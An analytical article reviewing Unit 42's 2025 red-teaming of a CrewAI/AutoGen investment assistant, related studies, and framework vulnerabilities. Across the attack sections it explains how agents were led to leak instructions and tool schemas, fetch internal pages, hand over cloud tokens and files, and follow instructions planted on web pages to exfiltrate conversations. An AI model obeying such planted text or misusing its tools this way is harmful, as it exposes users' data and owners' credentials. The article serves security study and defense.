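# Unit 42's 2025 report on threats to AI agents built with CrewAI and AutoGen

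## What did Unit 42 build and test?

*AI Agents Are Here. So Are the Threats* is a report on the security of AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do and does it through other software. Unit 42, the threat research team of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, published it on May 1, 2025. Its authors, Jay Chen and Royce Lu, built the same investment assistant with two open-source libraries, CrewAI and AutoGen, and ran the same nine attacks on both versions. They concluded that most of the risk comes from how developers design and configure an application and connect it to other software, and that the libraries themselves are not at fault.

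According to the pretalx speaker profile *Jay Chen*, Chen worked in cloud security before moving to AI, which may explain why two of the nine attacks target the machine that hosts the assistant. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect AI agents, and the report recommends them by name. Longterm Wiki's *EchoLeak exploit (CVE-2025-32711)* reproduces the report's title, byline and date but wrongly describes it as an analysis of EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Chen and Lu never mention.

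### Agents, tools and frameworks

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To look up a share price or change a row in a database, it needs a tool, which is a function that the surrounding program runs when the model calls it, such as a web reader, a database query or a code interpreter. The developer gives the model a description of each tool's name, inputs and outputs, called the tool schema. To use a tool, the model writes out the tool's name and inputs. The program runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

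CrewAI and AutoGen are agent frameworks. These libraries let developers connect models, tools and several cooperating agents without writing the agent loop from scratch.

Tools expose agents to old software vulnerabilities such as SQL injection. Suppose a developer writes a function that lists a customer's transactions over a given number of days, and builds the database command by pasting that number into it. If the input contains part of a database command instead of a number, the database runs that too. Unlike a chatbot with no database, an agent with this tool is vulnerable, because the model writes the function's input and what it writes depends on the text it has read. Unit 42 also lists remote code execution and broken access control among the familiar weaknesses that tools introduce. The tools often come from different sources and use different programming languages, and an agent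 inherits the flaws of every tool it uses.

The other half of the problem is that the model can't reliably tell instructions from material to work on, since the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach it as text. This allows prompt injection, which is text that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads, such as a web page. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025), a follow-up study from Cal Poly Pomona, credits Greshake and colleagues with introducing the indirect form in 2023.

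### The investment assistant

The test application is an assistant for people who own shares, and it has three agents. The orchestration agent talks to the user, decides which of the other two should handle a request, and combines their results into a reply. The news agent finds and summarizes financial news about a company or an industry. The stock agent, which some of the attack inputs call the "Portfolio Management Agent", manages the user's portfolio. The orchestration agent has none of the application's five main tools.

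| Tool | Agent that holds it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine | News agent | Finds links to financial news through Google |
| Web content reader | News agent | Fetches a web page and extracts its text |
| Database | Stock agent | Reads and updates portfolios, buys and sells shares, shows past transactions |
| Stock | Stock agent | Fetches historical share prices from Nasdaq |
| Code interpreter | Stock agent | Runs Python code to draw charts of the portfolio |

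The database tool is a set of functions. One lists recent transactions and another fetches a single transaction by its number, and each has a flaw that one of the attacks exploits. For the search engine and the web reader, Unit 42 used CrewAI's ready-made implementations. Unit 42 states that the two builds share their tools, so the AutoGen version apparently uses CrewAI's web reader too. Sharing tools makes the comparison between the frameworks cleaner, but it also prevents the test from detecting differences between the tools that each framework's developers supply.

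Users type their requests at a command line. The sample requests include showing news about Palo Alto Networks, recommending how to rebalance a portfolio, and buying two shares, so the assistant can make changes as well as look things up. It uses a single database of invented users, portfolios and transactions. Because the application serves many users, a tool that doesn't check who is asking can give one customer's records to another.

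The assistant keeps a conversation in memory only until the user exits, so nothing an attacker types can affect a later session. Agents can also have long-term memory, and Lu and Chen covered the risk this creates in a separate article in October 2025.

A harmless request shows how the parts fit together. Take one of the team's own samples, a plot of the portfolio's performance over the past 30 days. Unit 42 does not trace it step by step, but the parts it describes imply roughly this path:

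1. The user types the request. The orchestration agent's model reads it along with its own instructions and a description of what the other agents do.
2. The model picks the stock agent, whose role covers portfolios and charts, and passes the work on.
3. The stock agent calls the database tool to find out which shares the user owns, and the stock tool to get a month of prices.
4. The stock agent's model writes a short Python program that draws the chart, and calls the code interpreter to run it.
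5. The interpreter runs the program inside a container, an isolated environment on the host machine, and saves the image in a folder that the container shares with the host.
6. The stock agent reports the result, and the user gets a chart.

No strict rule sends portfolio questions to the stock agent. According to Unit 42, the orchestration agent typically forwards a task to whichever agent the request names, so a user can steer a request by mentioning an agent. The program in step 4 is new each time, so the developer has no chance to review it before it runs. The agent and the interpreter need some way to exchange files, which the shared folder in step 5 provides, but the program can also access everything else in that folder.

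### Delegation and handoff

The two builds differ at step 2. In CrewAI, the orchestration agent delegates a task to the stock agent, waits for the output and works it into its own reply, keeping control throughout. Nguyen and Husain, who built a seven-agent university assistant on the same two frameworks, compare this arrangement to a hub with spokes. The specialist agents never communicate with each other directly, and the orchestrator often summarizes or rewords a request before passing it on, so a specialist may never see what the user typed.

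The AutoGen build uses a pattern called Swarm, in which the orchestration agent hands the whole conversation to another agent. It has a built-in transfer tool for each coworker, with a description of what that coworker does. When the model calls one of these tools, that coworker takes over. Nguyen and Husain explain that the receiving agent gets the complete conversation history, including the user's original words, and stays in charge until it finishes the task or transfers control again. In their own AutoGen system, specialists could also transfer directly to other specialists.

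A user who wants a chart would probably not notice the difference between the two builds. An attacker has to allow for it, because an input that asks for delegation suits CrewAI and one that asks for a transfer suits AutoGen. Unit 42 therefore worded many of its inputs differently for the two builds. The attacks it describes as the same on both have the same goal and exploit the same weakness, but their wording sometimes differs.

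### Who the attacker is

In eight of the nine scenarios, the attacker is an ordinary user of the assistant, who can type requests to the orchestration agent and can reach the other two agents only by getting it to involve them. In six of these scenarios, the victim is the assistant's owner, who loses internal details, files or credentials. In the other two, other customers lose their transaction records as well.

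In the ninth scenario, the user is the victim instead of the attacker. The attacker never talks to the assistant and can be anyone able to plant text on a web page that the assistant may read, for example by compromising a site that the intended victims often visit. Unit 42 assumes that this attacker already knows the name and schema of the web reader, information that one of the other eight attacks obtains.

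Every malicious request is the first message in a new session. This keeps the scenarios simple but probably understates the risk, because a real attacker can try again, rephrase, or build up to a request over several messages. Nguyen and Husain cite work by Li and colleagues in which attacks spread over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses where the reported success rates of automated attacks were in the single digits.

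Unit 42 classifies the attacks using seven threat categories from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. They are prompt injection, tool misuse (getting an agent to abuse its tools), goal manipulation (changing what the agent is trying to achieve), identity spoofing (posing as an agent or a user, often with stolen credentials), unexpected code execution, communication poisoning (inserting false information into the messages between agents) and resource overload. Unit 42's company, Palo Alto Networks (2025), had announced two weeks before the report that it sponsors OWASP's initiative on agent security. The categories do not separate the nine attacks very well, since Unit 42 files all nine under prompt injection. It files none under resource overload, so it did not test that threat.

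### Limits of the design

Unit 42 doesn't report success rates or the number of trials. This matters more for language models than for most software, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Readers can't tell an attack that works once in twenty attempts from one that works every time, so each scenario is best read as evidence that an attack can succeed. The missing counts also weaken the comparison between the frameworks, since an attack that works on both could work far more often on one. The team published its source code and datasets in a repository named stock_advisory_assistant, so other researchers can run the attacks and measure the success rates themselves.

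Unit 42 also built the assistant that it attacked. The assistant has a web reader with unrestricted network access and database functions that contain the flaws the attackers exploit. Building the target is a reasonable way to find out what an agent will do with a faulty tool, but it can't establish how common such tools are in applications that companies run, and Unit 42 gives no figures on that.

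The report's text does not name the language models used, stating only that both builds use the same ones. It also claims that the risks are not specific to any framework "or model". The two builds provide some evidence that the risks are not specific to one framework, but the report presents no comparison between models. Without the models' names, it is hard to judge how far the results apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

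Nguyen and Husain write that Unit 42 tested only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They cite only Unit 42's report, which does not contain this information. They also write that Unit 42 showed that GPT-4o, when run as an agent, carried out attacks it refused as a chatbot, but the report contains no such comparison. GPT-4o would have been an unsurprising choice in early 2025, but its use has not been confirmed.

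## How did the nine attacks work?

Three of the nine attacks reveal how the assistant is built, and three use working tools in ways their developer didn't intend. Two exploit programming errors in the database tool. The last starts from a web page instead of a request by the attacker.

| What the attacker wants | Agent and tool | Weakness | What the attacker obtains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A list of the agents | Orchestration agent | It has to know its coworkers, and will describe them | The agents and their roles |
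| The agents' instructions | All three agents | The orchestration agent relays questions to any agent the user names | Roles, goals and rules |
| The tool schemas | All three agents | Same as above | Names, inputs and outputs of the tools |
| A page on a private server | News agent, web reader | The reader can fetch any address, including internal ones | The page's contents |
| Files from the host machine | Stock agent, code interpreter | The shared folder contains credential files | Credentials |
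| Access to the cloud account | Stock agent, code interpreter | The container can reach the metadata service | A service account's access token |
| All customers' transactions | Stock agent, database tool | A function pastes its input into a database command | Rows of the transaction table |
| Another customer's transaction | Stock agent, database tool | A function never checks who owns the record | That customer's record |
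| A user's conversation | News agent, web reader | The assistant follows instructions it finds on a web page | A summary of the conversation |

### Learning the system's layout

The orchestration agent needs a list of the available agents and what each one does to delegate work, so its model always has access to that information. An attacker who asks for the list only has to make sure that the orchestration agent answers the request itself instead of delegating it.

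To get the other two agents' instructions, the attacker also has to name the agent and ask for the question to be passed to it. The orchestration agent usually complies, since relaying requests is its job and, according to Unit 42, no strict rule governs delegation. Nothing in the delegation step checks whether a customer should be asking the question. In the CrewAI version, the stock agent then receives the question from a coworker agent, with little to show that it came from outside.

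This route lets the attacker ask each agent the same question in turn. Asking about instructions reveals each agent's role, goals and rules, and asking about tools reveals the tool schemas.

This information helps an attacker carry out the other attacks, which obtain money or customer data. To misuse a database function on purpose, an attacker needs to know that it exists and what input it takes. Knowing where the shared folder is helps an attacker steal files from it, and developers often write its location into the tool's description or the agent's instructions.

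Unit 42 ran its nine scenarios separately, but in *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, from April 2026, it completed such a sequence. The target was a sample energy-management application for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for building agents, with one supervisor agent and three specialist agents. The supervisor's standard instructions forbade it to reveal its agents and tools, but it still described them in general terms, which was enough to work out what each specialist did. The team extracted the tools' inputs and outputs, then got the solar panel agent to open a support ticket that granted the attacker a refund and free credits. Amazon's optional filter for prompt attacks was off during these tests. It stopped all of the attacks when Unit 42 switched it on.

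Keeping a tool's schema secret offers little protection. The investment assistant's web reader comes with CrewAI, whose code is public, so an attacker who guesses that an application uses this tool can look up the schema without asking any agent.

### Misusing tools that work

The web reader has no restrictions on which pages it can fetch. It runs inside the owner's network, so it can reach machines that an outsider can't. In the fourth scenario, the attacker asks the assistant to read a "news" site that is really a private web server on that network. The orchestration agent passes the request to the news agent as usual, the reader fetches the page, and the attacker gets the contents in the reply.

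This attack is a variant of server-side request forgery (SSRF), an old technique in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address that they can't reach directly. It works because companies often don't require a login for internal pages, assuming that only insiders can open them. Unit 42 adds that an attacker could repeat the request with different addresses to find out which machines are on the network.

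The fifth and sixth scenarios use the code interpreter. The fifth exploits the folder that the interpreter's container shares with the host machine. If the developer has shared too much, such as a whole project directory, that folder may hold passwords, keys or source code as well as charts. The attacker has the stock agent run a program that searches the folder for credentials and reports what it finds. Unit 42 notes that most leading models have safeguards against printing secrets, and it wrote the attack input to get around them.

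In the sixth scenario, the attacker steals a credential from the cloud provider's metadata service rather than from a file. The service is an internal address where programs on a virtual machine can look up details about that machine, including an access token for its service account, which is an account that belongs to software instead of a person. With the token, a program can use the company's cloud storage or databases without keeping a password on disk. This is safe only if every program on the machine can be trusted. The attacker's program runs in the container on that machine, and Unit 42's container could reach Google Cloud's metadata service. The program requests the token, and the stock agent returns it to the attacker.

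Anyone who holds a token of this kind can use it, until it expires, to send the cloud provider requests that appear to come from the assistant's own machine. The damage depends on what the owner allowed the service account to do. If the account can only read one folder of price data, the thief gets only that folder, but if it can read all of the company's storage or manage other machines, the thief can reach parts of the company's cloud that have nothing to do with the investment assistant. This is therefore potentially the most damaging of the nine scenarios. Unit 42 names both impersonation of the agent and a wider takeover as possible consequences, but its demonstration ends with the theft of the token.

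### Exploiting flawed tools

The database tool has two functions that a careful developer would not release. The one that lists recent transactions is vulnerable to SQL injection. The attacker dictates the input, the stock agent's model copies it into the function call, and the database returns rows belonging to all customers. Unit 42 capped the result at 20 rows to fit the model's output limit. The model does little more than pass the input along, and in an ordinary web application the attacker would type the same input into a form.

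The other function fetches a single transaction by its number. Its flaw is broken object-level authorization (BOLA), meaning a program returns a record by its identifier without checking that the person asking may see it. Suppose Ana and Ben are customers, Ana's last purchase is transaction 1041, and Ben's is 1042.

1. Ana asks the assistant to show her transaction 1042.
2. The orchestration agent passes the request to the stock agent, which handles transactions.
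3. The stock agent's model calls the function with the number 1042.
4. The function finds record 1042 in the database and returns it.
5. The assistant shows Ana what Ben bought.

Nothing goes wrong until the fourth step. Ana's request has the same form as a request for her own transaction, and she might have mistyped the number. The request is improper only because the record belongs to Ben. That fact is in the database, and the model doesn't have it before making the call. Unit 42 points out that such attacks are hard to detect because the input shows no sign of malice.

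Palo Alto Networks distinguishes two permissions that are easy to run together. One is permission to use a function, and Ana has it, because customers are supposed to look up transactions. The other is permission to see a particular record, which Ana lacks for 1042 and which the function never checks. The remedy is to check it on the server, in the database command itself. The first command below has the flaw and the second doesn't:

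```
SELECT * FROM transactions WHERE id = :requested_id

SELECT * FROM transactions WHERE id = :requested_id
                             AND owner_id = :logged_in_user
```

With the second command, Ana's request matches no row, so the assistant has none of Ben's data to show her. Rephrasing the request wouldn't help. Even if she persuaded the model that she was Ben, the database would still compare the record's owner with the account that logged in.

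This only works if the owner's identity comes from the login. A developer might instead add the customer's number to the tool schema and let the model fill it in. Ana could then ask for transaction 1042 as customer Ben, and the check would pass. *API 01:2019 — Broken object level authorization*, a guide to OWASP's 2019 list of weaknesses in programming interfaces, warns against the same mistake in ordinary software and tells developers to use the identity stored in the session rather than identifiers that the client sends. In an agent application, developers should distrust the model's output as much as input from the client, because the user can influence it. The guide also recommends random record numbers, which would make it harder for Ana to guess the number of Ben's record but wouldn't protect the record once she had the number.

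The check also works only if the function treats the number purely as data. If the function pastes its input into the SQL command, as the listing function does, an attacker can use SQL injection to bypass the ownership condition.

BOLA is a common and well-known flaw. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the top vulnerability on OWASP's list for programming interfaces. In separate research, Unit 42 said these flaws are usually easy to exploit by hand but hard to find automatically, partly because detecting them requires understanding the application's logic. For example, a scanner can recognize a dangerously built database command but can't easily determine that transactions are private while share prices are public.

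### Attacks that need no injection

A key finding of Unit 42's report is that attackers don't always need prompt injection to compromise an agent. This finding is more convincing than the report's classification of all nine attacks as prompt injection, which seems to conflict with it.

In the BOLA scenario, the model follows its developer's instructions, so the attack isn't prompt injection, which makes a model depart from them. The developer wanted the stock agent to show customers their transactions, a customer asked for one by number, and the agent called the right function with the right input. Calling this prompt injection would make the term cover every request a customer makes of a faulty tool, and it would no longer identify a distinct kind of attack.

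The web-reading request is less clear-cut. The attacker needs no trick to reach the news agent and overrides no rule, and reading web pages is the agent's job. But the attacker also presents an internal server as a news site. Whether the model departs from its instructions depends on how narrowly the developer wrote them. The attacker has to deceive the model if the developer told it to read only public financial news, but if the developer just told it to read the pages users ask for, the model is following its instructions.

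Unit 42 attributes the finding to "poorly scoped or unsecured prompts" and recommends instructions that block out-of-scope requests and attempts to extract instructions and tool schemas. This fits the web reader and the attacks on the system's layout. The BOLA attack, however, shows that an application can leak customer data even when its model behaves as intended. Ana's request was within scope, so better instructions wouldn't have helped, and Unit 42 doesn't include prompt changes in its remedies for that scenario.

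### Indirect prompt injection

The ninth scenario, in which the attacker never talks to the assistant, has three stages:

1. A customer asks for news, and the news agent's web reader fetches a page from a site that the attacker has compromised.
2. The page contains instructions for the assistant, which tell it to fetch a second page from the attacker's own site and to include a summary of the conversation in the request.
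3. The assistant complies, and the summary arrives at the attacker's server.

This attack exploits the web reader twice, first to bring in the attacker's instructions and then to send the data out. The second step is possible because the web reader has unrestricted network access, which also exposed the private server in the fourth scenario.

In the other scenarios the attacker is the user, so there is no reason to steal a conversation the attacker has already seen. In this one the victim is a customer, who may have just asked the assistant to display a portfolio or buy shares. The assistant acts on the customer's behalf and has access to the customer's information, and the planted text lets the attacker exploit that access. An ordinary question about the news is enough to expose the customer. Unit 42 lists the assistant's owner as a second victim.

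The investment assistant does not keep conversations after the user exits, so an attacker can steal data from only one session. For Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from October 2025, Lu and Chen built a travel assistant that did not have this limit. It ran on Amazon Bedrock with long-term memory, in which a model summarizes each session and the summary is added to the agent's instructions in later ones. A malicious page inserted instructions into the summary. The assistant behaved normally while the user was looking at the page, but sent the user's conversations to the attacker in later sessions. Developers can set Bedrock to keep these memories for up to 365 days. As in the energy-management test, the team had left Amazon's filter off, and Amazon's representatives said that turning it on provides effective protection.

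Harmful instructions can also come from another agent. In a technique Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling, a malicious remote agent uses a shared session to slip extra instructions to the agent that gave it a task. In two demonstrations from October 2025, the technique got a financial assistant to disclose its chat history and to buy ten shares the user hadn't ordered. Unit 42 had not seen the technique in real attacks, and it considers the risk lower where one operator controls all the agents, as in the investment assistant.

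### Hidden instructions on live websites

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, ten months after the original report, gives evidence that people plant instructions for AI systems on real web pages. It draws on data that Palo Alto Networks collects about web pages. It describes twelve cases in detail and identifies 22 techniques for hiding or wording the instructions.

The most elaborate case dates from December 2025. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated customer comments also contained hidden instructions for AI ad reviewers to approve it. The attacker made 24 separate attempts on the page, apparently hoping that one would get through. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind on a real site. Other pages were designed to make agents buy running shoes, send $5,000 to an attacker's payment account, delete a database,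 or rate a job candidate as extremely qualified.

Many of the attempts were much less serious. The most common aim, in 28.6% of Unit 42's detections, was to make a model produce irrelevant output. Data destruction accounted for 14.2%, and getting past AI content moderation for 9.5%. Most attempts were also unsophisticated, and 37.8% of the instructions were ordinary visible text on the page. These percentages cover only what Unit 42 detected, so they don't show how common such pages are on the web.

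It is also unclear whether any of the attacks worked. Unit 42 had little insight into this, so it graded severity by what the attacker was trying to achieve. A page with a one-line instruction for an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if no agent has followed it. For the advertisement case, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a review system in use. Its statement that attackers are actively weaponizing the technique fairly describes the attempts, but the report doesn't document harm.

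Other companies have found such attempts too. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google and the security company Forcepoint published evidence from live pages in the same week. Google searched a collection of two to three billion pages crawled per month. The ninth scenario's starting point, a web page with instructions planted for an AI agent, is therefore well documented, but the theft that follows is not. None of the twelve cases that Unit 42 describes tries to send a user's conversation to an outsider. The closest is a personal website whose footer asks for contact details from the reader's company.

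## Do the risks depend on the framework?

Unit 42 argues that the weaknesses are "largely framework-agnostic". It built the same investment assistant in CrewAI and AutoGen, with the same instructions, models and tools, and all nine attacks worked on both versions. It therefore blames insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools.

Unit 42's report is good evidence that each attack can work on either framework, but it doesn't give success rates, so it can't show that each attack works equally often on both.

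The argument also doesn't rule out a weakness in the frameworks, because one that CrewAI and AutoGen share would produce the same results as a weakness in the application. For example, if neither framework checks whether a customer may question an internal agent, attackers could extract the agents' instructions on both, even though a check in the framework might have stopped them.

Many inputs were worded differently for the CrewAI and AutoGen builds. This does little to weaken the claim that the attacks can succeed on both, since a real attacker would also adapt the wording. It would matter in a comparison of success rates, because a difference could come from the wording instead of the framework.

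### How often the attacks succeed

In December 2025, Nguyen and Husain measured how often 13 attacks, many of them adapted from Unit 42's, succeeded against their seven-agent university assistant. They ran each attack with five models on both frameworks, for a total of 130 tests. The AutoGen version rejected 34 of its 65 attacks (52.3%), and the CrewAI version rejected 20 of 65 (30.8%).

| Model | Rejected on AutoGen (of 13) | Rejected on CrewAI (of 13) | Attacks that succeeded only on CrewAI |
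| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 | 4 |

All 13 attacks succeeded with at least one model on each framework, which supports Unit 42's claim that the weaknesses exist on both. But the attacks succeeded more often on CrewAI. Of the 65 combinations of a model and an attack, 31 succeeded on both frameworks, 20 on neither, 14 only on CrewAI and none only on AutoGen.

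If the differences between the frameworks were only noise, a 14–0 split would be as unlikely as 14 coin tosses all landing the same way. The tests aren't independent, so the real odds are less extreme than that, but chance alone is still a poor explanation. The two versions probably differ in some systematic way, though the framework may not be the cause.

Ten of the 14 differences come from Grok 2 and Nova Pro. For the other three models combined, the refusal rates are much closer, at 46.2% on AutoGen and 35.9% on CrewAI. Nguyen and Husain believe Unit 42 used GPT-4o, whose results differed between the frameworks on only one attack. A test of GPT-4o alone would therefore have found the two frameworks almost equally vulnerable.

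Grok 2 and Nova Pro tied for the most rejections on AutoGen, at 61.5% of attacks each, but Grok 2 had the fewest on CrewAI, so a model's ranking can depend on the framework. Nguyen and Husain rank the models by their average over both frameworks, which hides this. The 46% they report as the rejection rate of even the best configurations is Nova Pro's average, which is lower than its rate on AutoGen.

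Most of the 14 differences concern the less harmful attacks. In nine, the CrewAI version revealed something about its agents, instructions or tools that the AutoGen version didn't. Of the other five, one involves a legitimate request that the researchers counted as an attack, and one involves a search for secrets in files, where Grok 2 apparently made up its answer. In the last three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to get a cloud access token, Nova Pro tried to read an internal web page, and GPT-4o followed instructions planted in a news text.

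### Is the framework the cause?

Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap to how each framework passes work between agents. In their view, AutoGen's explicit handoffs give the model another chance to refuse, and an agent with the full conversation may recognize an attack that a CrewAI orchestrator's summary would hide. They also argue that an attacker has to get past several AutoGen agents that each judge the request, while CrewAI's specialists tend to do what the orchestrator assigns.

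These explanations are plausible but untested. The experiment never changed one of these features while keeping the rest of the system the same, for example by giving CrewAI's specialists the full conversation to see whether they refused more often. The explanations also can't account for every difference. In two of the attacks, the attacker asks the orchestration agent to answer by itself, so no handoff takes place. Three of the 14 differences come from these two attacks.

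The wording of the attacks is another possible cause. Nguyen and Husain describe their attacks as identical across frameworks, but their appendix gives different wordings for 11 of the 13. In one attack, the CrewAI version asks the orchestration agent for its own tools, while the AutoGen version asks for another agent's. GPT-4o's results differ between frameworks only on the planted-instructions attack, whose two versions send the data to different addresses.

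The results also don't clearly show that wording explains the differences between the frameworks. For the two attacks with identical wording, the frameworks differed on two of the ten combinations of model and attack, compared with 12 of 55 for the other 11 attacks. Both rates are about a fifth, but ten combinations are very few, and the two that differed both involve Nova Pro.

The scoring makes the refusal rates harder to interpret. An attempt counts as a success if the agent tried to carry out the attack, even if something outside the model blocked it. Nguyen and Husain built their database tools to treat inputs purely as data, which should defeat SQL injection, so a "success" there probably means the model passed the malicious input along, not that the database leaked anything. Grok 2 on CrewAI ran code to request a cloud access token and failed because the test machine wasn't on Google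 Cloud. Counting that as a success is fair, since the request might well have worked on a Google Cloud machine.

Some rejections have little to do with security. An agent that goes in circles, or keeps transferring a request without making progress, counts as having rejected the attack. Nguyen and Husain saw this mostly with Nova Pro, so some of AutoGen's advantage may come from faulty handoffs. The researchers also included a legitimate request for a student's record by number as a baseline check. Nova Pro answered it on CrewAI but not on AutoGen, which counts in AutoGen's favor. Excluding this request barely changes the overall refusal rates, which become 51.7% on AutoGen and 30.0% on CrewAI.

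The researchers apparently ran each test once, so repeating the tests could change individual results. Newer models have also replaced all five. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the two frameworks are equally easy to attack, but it only weakly supports Nguyen and Husain's suggestion that AutoGen offers stronger baseline security.

### A comparison of two different applications

Kumar, Birur and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, concluded in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) that Unit 42 was right. They attacked two applications through their ordinary interfaces, without using any knowledge of the code. One was a restaurant receptionist they had built themselves, a single CrewAI agent with five tools for handling reservations. The other was the AutoGen version of Unit 42's investment assistant.

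They tested each application with four models. An automated system generated 120 attack scenarios, mostly multi-turn conversations, for each of seven risk categories. GPT-4o then scored the responses against yes-or-no criteria, and people reviewed the high-risk findings. Averaged over the models and categories, the receptionist's risk score was 29.49 out of 100 and the investment assistant's was 40.53.

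The study can't isolate the effect of the framework, because the application, the number of agents and the tools all change with it. On the raw scores, CrewAI looks safer than AutoGen, the reverse of Nguyen and Husain's result. But a receptionist that takes bookings may have less to leak than an assistant that manages portfolios. Unit 42 had published its assistant in both frameworks, so running the same scenarios on both versions would have been a much better test.

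Kumar and colleagues base their conclusion on the pattern of scores rather than the averages. In both applications, the two riskiest categories are privacy and governance, by which they mean an agent pursuing something other than its intended goal. The high-risk categories also stay broadly the same across models. This pattern fits Unit 42's view, but the scoring could also produce it. If the criteria for governance are easier to violate than those for tool misuse, governance will score higher in any application.

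It is also unclear exactly what the study tested. It describes the investment assistant as a market analyst, a portfolio manager and a trading assistant that take turns in a group chat and make simulated trades. That doesn't match Unit 42's description of its three agents and their handoffs. The study adds little to the case for or against Unit 42's claim.

### Flaws in the frameworks' own software

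Unit 42 also makes the stronger claim that CrewAI and AutoGen are "NOT vulnerable". None of its nine attacks needed a flaw in the core of either framework, but the claim did not hold up in 2026 as a general statement about the two projects.

In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers disclose security flaws, published four vulnerabilities that Yarden Porat of the company Cyata had found in CrewAI. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) attributes one to CrewAI's code interpreter and the other three to insecure default settings.

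Two of the four flaws arose when the container that should isolate the agent's code was unavailable and the code interpreter switched to a weaker sandbox, which an attacker could escape. CrewAI replied that its documentation described this behavior, but acknowledged that users might expect the container's protection throughout. The third flaw let search tools fetch internal addresses, and the fourth let a file-loading tool read any file on the server. An attacker who could influence an agent that has the code interpreter, either directly or through planted text, could combine the four flaws to run code and steal credentials.

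CrewAI had removed the code interpreter by May 20, 2026, and now tells developers to use an external sandbox. It also added checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools. CrewAI says current releases fix all four flaws. According to an older passage still in the advisory, no complete patch is available, but CrewAI's statement is more recent.

CERT/CC doesn't specify which versions had the flaws, so it isn't clear whether the version Unit 42 used in 2025 had them. The flaws still show that a framework's defaults can expose an application. A developer who enabled the code interpreter and expected code to run in a container could end up with the weaker sandbox without choosing it.

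AutoGen's case is less direct. In June 2026, Microsoft, which created AutoGen, described an attack it calls AutoJack on AutoGen Studio, a graphical program for building prototypes with the framework. AutoJack combines three weaknesses in a channel that AutoGen Studio used to start other programs:

1. The channel accepted connections from web pages only if they appeared to come from the same machine. A page opened by a browsing agent on that machine could meet this condition.
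2. The program's login check skipped the channel.
3. The channel ran whatever command it received.

Together, these flaws let a malicious web page run a program on the developer's computer as soon as a browsing agent opened the page. The page's script started the program, so the model didn't have to follow any planted instructions once the page was open. Model-level defenses can therefore help only before the agent opens the page. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its demonstration, and AutoGen's maintainers fixed the source code.

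Microsoft and The Hacker News disagree about who was exposed. Microsoft states that the vulnerable part was never in a release on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The Hacker News downloaded two pre-release versions from PyPI and found it in both. When its article came out, neither version had been withdrawn and PyPI had no fixed version with the feature. Microsoft and The Hacker News agree that an ordinary installation was safe, because it fetches the latest stable version. They differ mostly on whether a pre-release counts as a release, but anyone who had installed one of those versions needed to replace it.

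AutoJack doesn't undermine Unit 42's experiment, since the investment assistant runs from a command line and doesn't use AutoGen Studio. Microsoft also warns against using AutoGen Studio in production. Still, the errors behind AutoJack were in the AutoGen project's own software, and developers could not have removed them by improving the instructions or tools in their applications.

### Tools that come with a framework

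Unit 42 separates flaws in a framework from unsafe tools, but its fourth scenario shows that this can be hard to do. In that scenario, one of CrewAI's ready-made tools, a web reader, fetched a page from a private server. Unit 42 counts the tool's unrestricted access as a problem with how the application was put together, whereas CERT/CC treated a very similar weakness in CrewAI's search tools as a vulnerability in CrewAI.

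It is reasonable to blame either the framework or the application. CrewAI supplied a tool that would fetch any address, and the developer gave customers access to it on a network with private pages. In practice, it matters who can fix the problem, because one change to the framework protects everyone who updates, while a fix in the application requires every developer to know about the danger and deal with it separately.

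CrewAI's new address checks are a change of the second kind. CrewAI's statement doesn't list the web reader among the tools the checks cover. If they do cover it, updating CrewAI would block the fourth scenario without any change to the assistant's design. Unit 42 also warns that the default settings of the containers most frameworks use to run code are often insufficient, which suggests that the frameworks play some part in the risk.

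Unit 42's claim is strongest for the two attacks on the database. A framework can't determine that transaction 1042 belongs to Ben unless the developer supplies that information, and it can't repair a badly written database function. The attacks that extract instructions or plant them in a web page depend partly on the framework. They are possible because models have difficulty telling instructions from other text, but the framework affects how much information an agent has about where a request came from.

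### Where the two frameworks stand now

CrewAI is still releasing new versions, but AutoGen is no longer under active development. Microsoft (2025) introduced a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, in October 2025. It combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft library for building agents. Microsoft told VentureBeat that AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches but no new features. The project page for Microsoft's *AutoGen* now describes it as community managed and directs new users to the successor.

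Microsoft (2026) declared Agent Framework ready for production on April 3, 2026, and urged AutoGen users to migrate. The framework keeps the handoff pattern that both Unit 42 and Nguyen and Husain used. According to Microsoft's migration guide, it also adds middleware, which AutoGen lacks. Middleware is code that runs around an agent's actions and can stop a tool call before it happens. It gives developers a place to put rules outside the model's instructions, but they still have to write those rules, so middleware doesn't make an application safe by itself. Neither Unit 42 nor Nguyen and Husain tested their attacks on this framework.

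Moving to the successor, Agent Framework, brought a different risk later in 2026. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI that stole access tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for services that build software. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* adds that the malicious code ran every time Python started. A developer who installed either version could have credentials stolen no matter how well they had designed their application.

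## How well do the five recommended defenses work?

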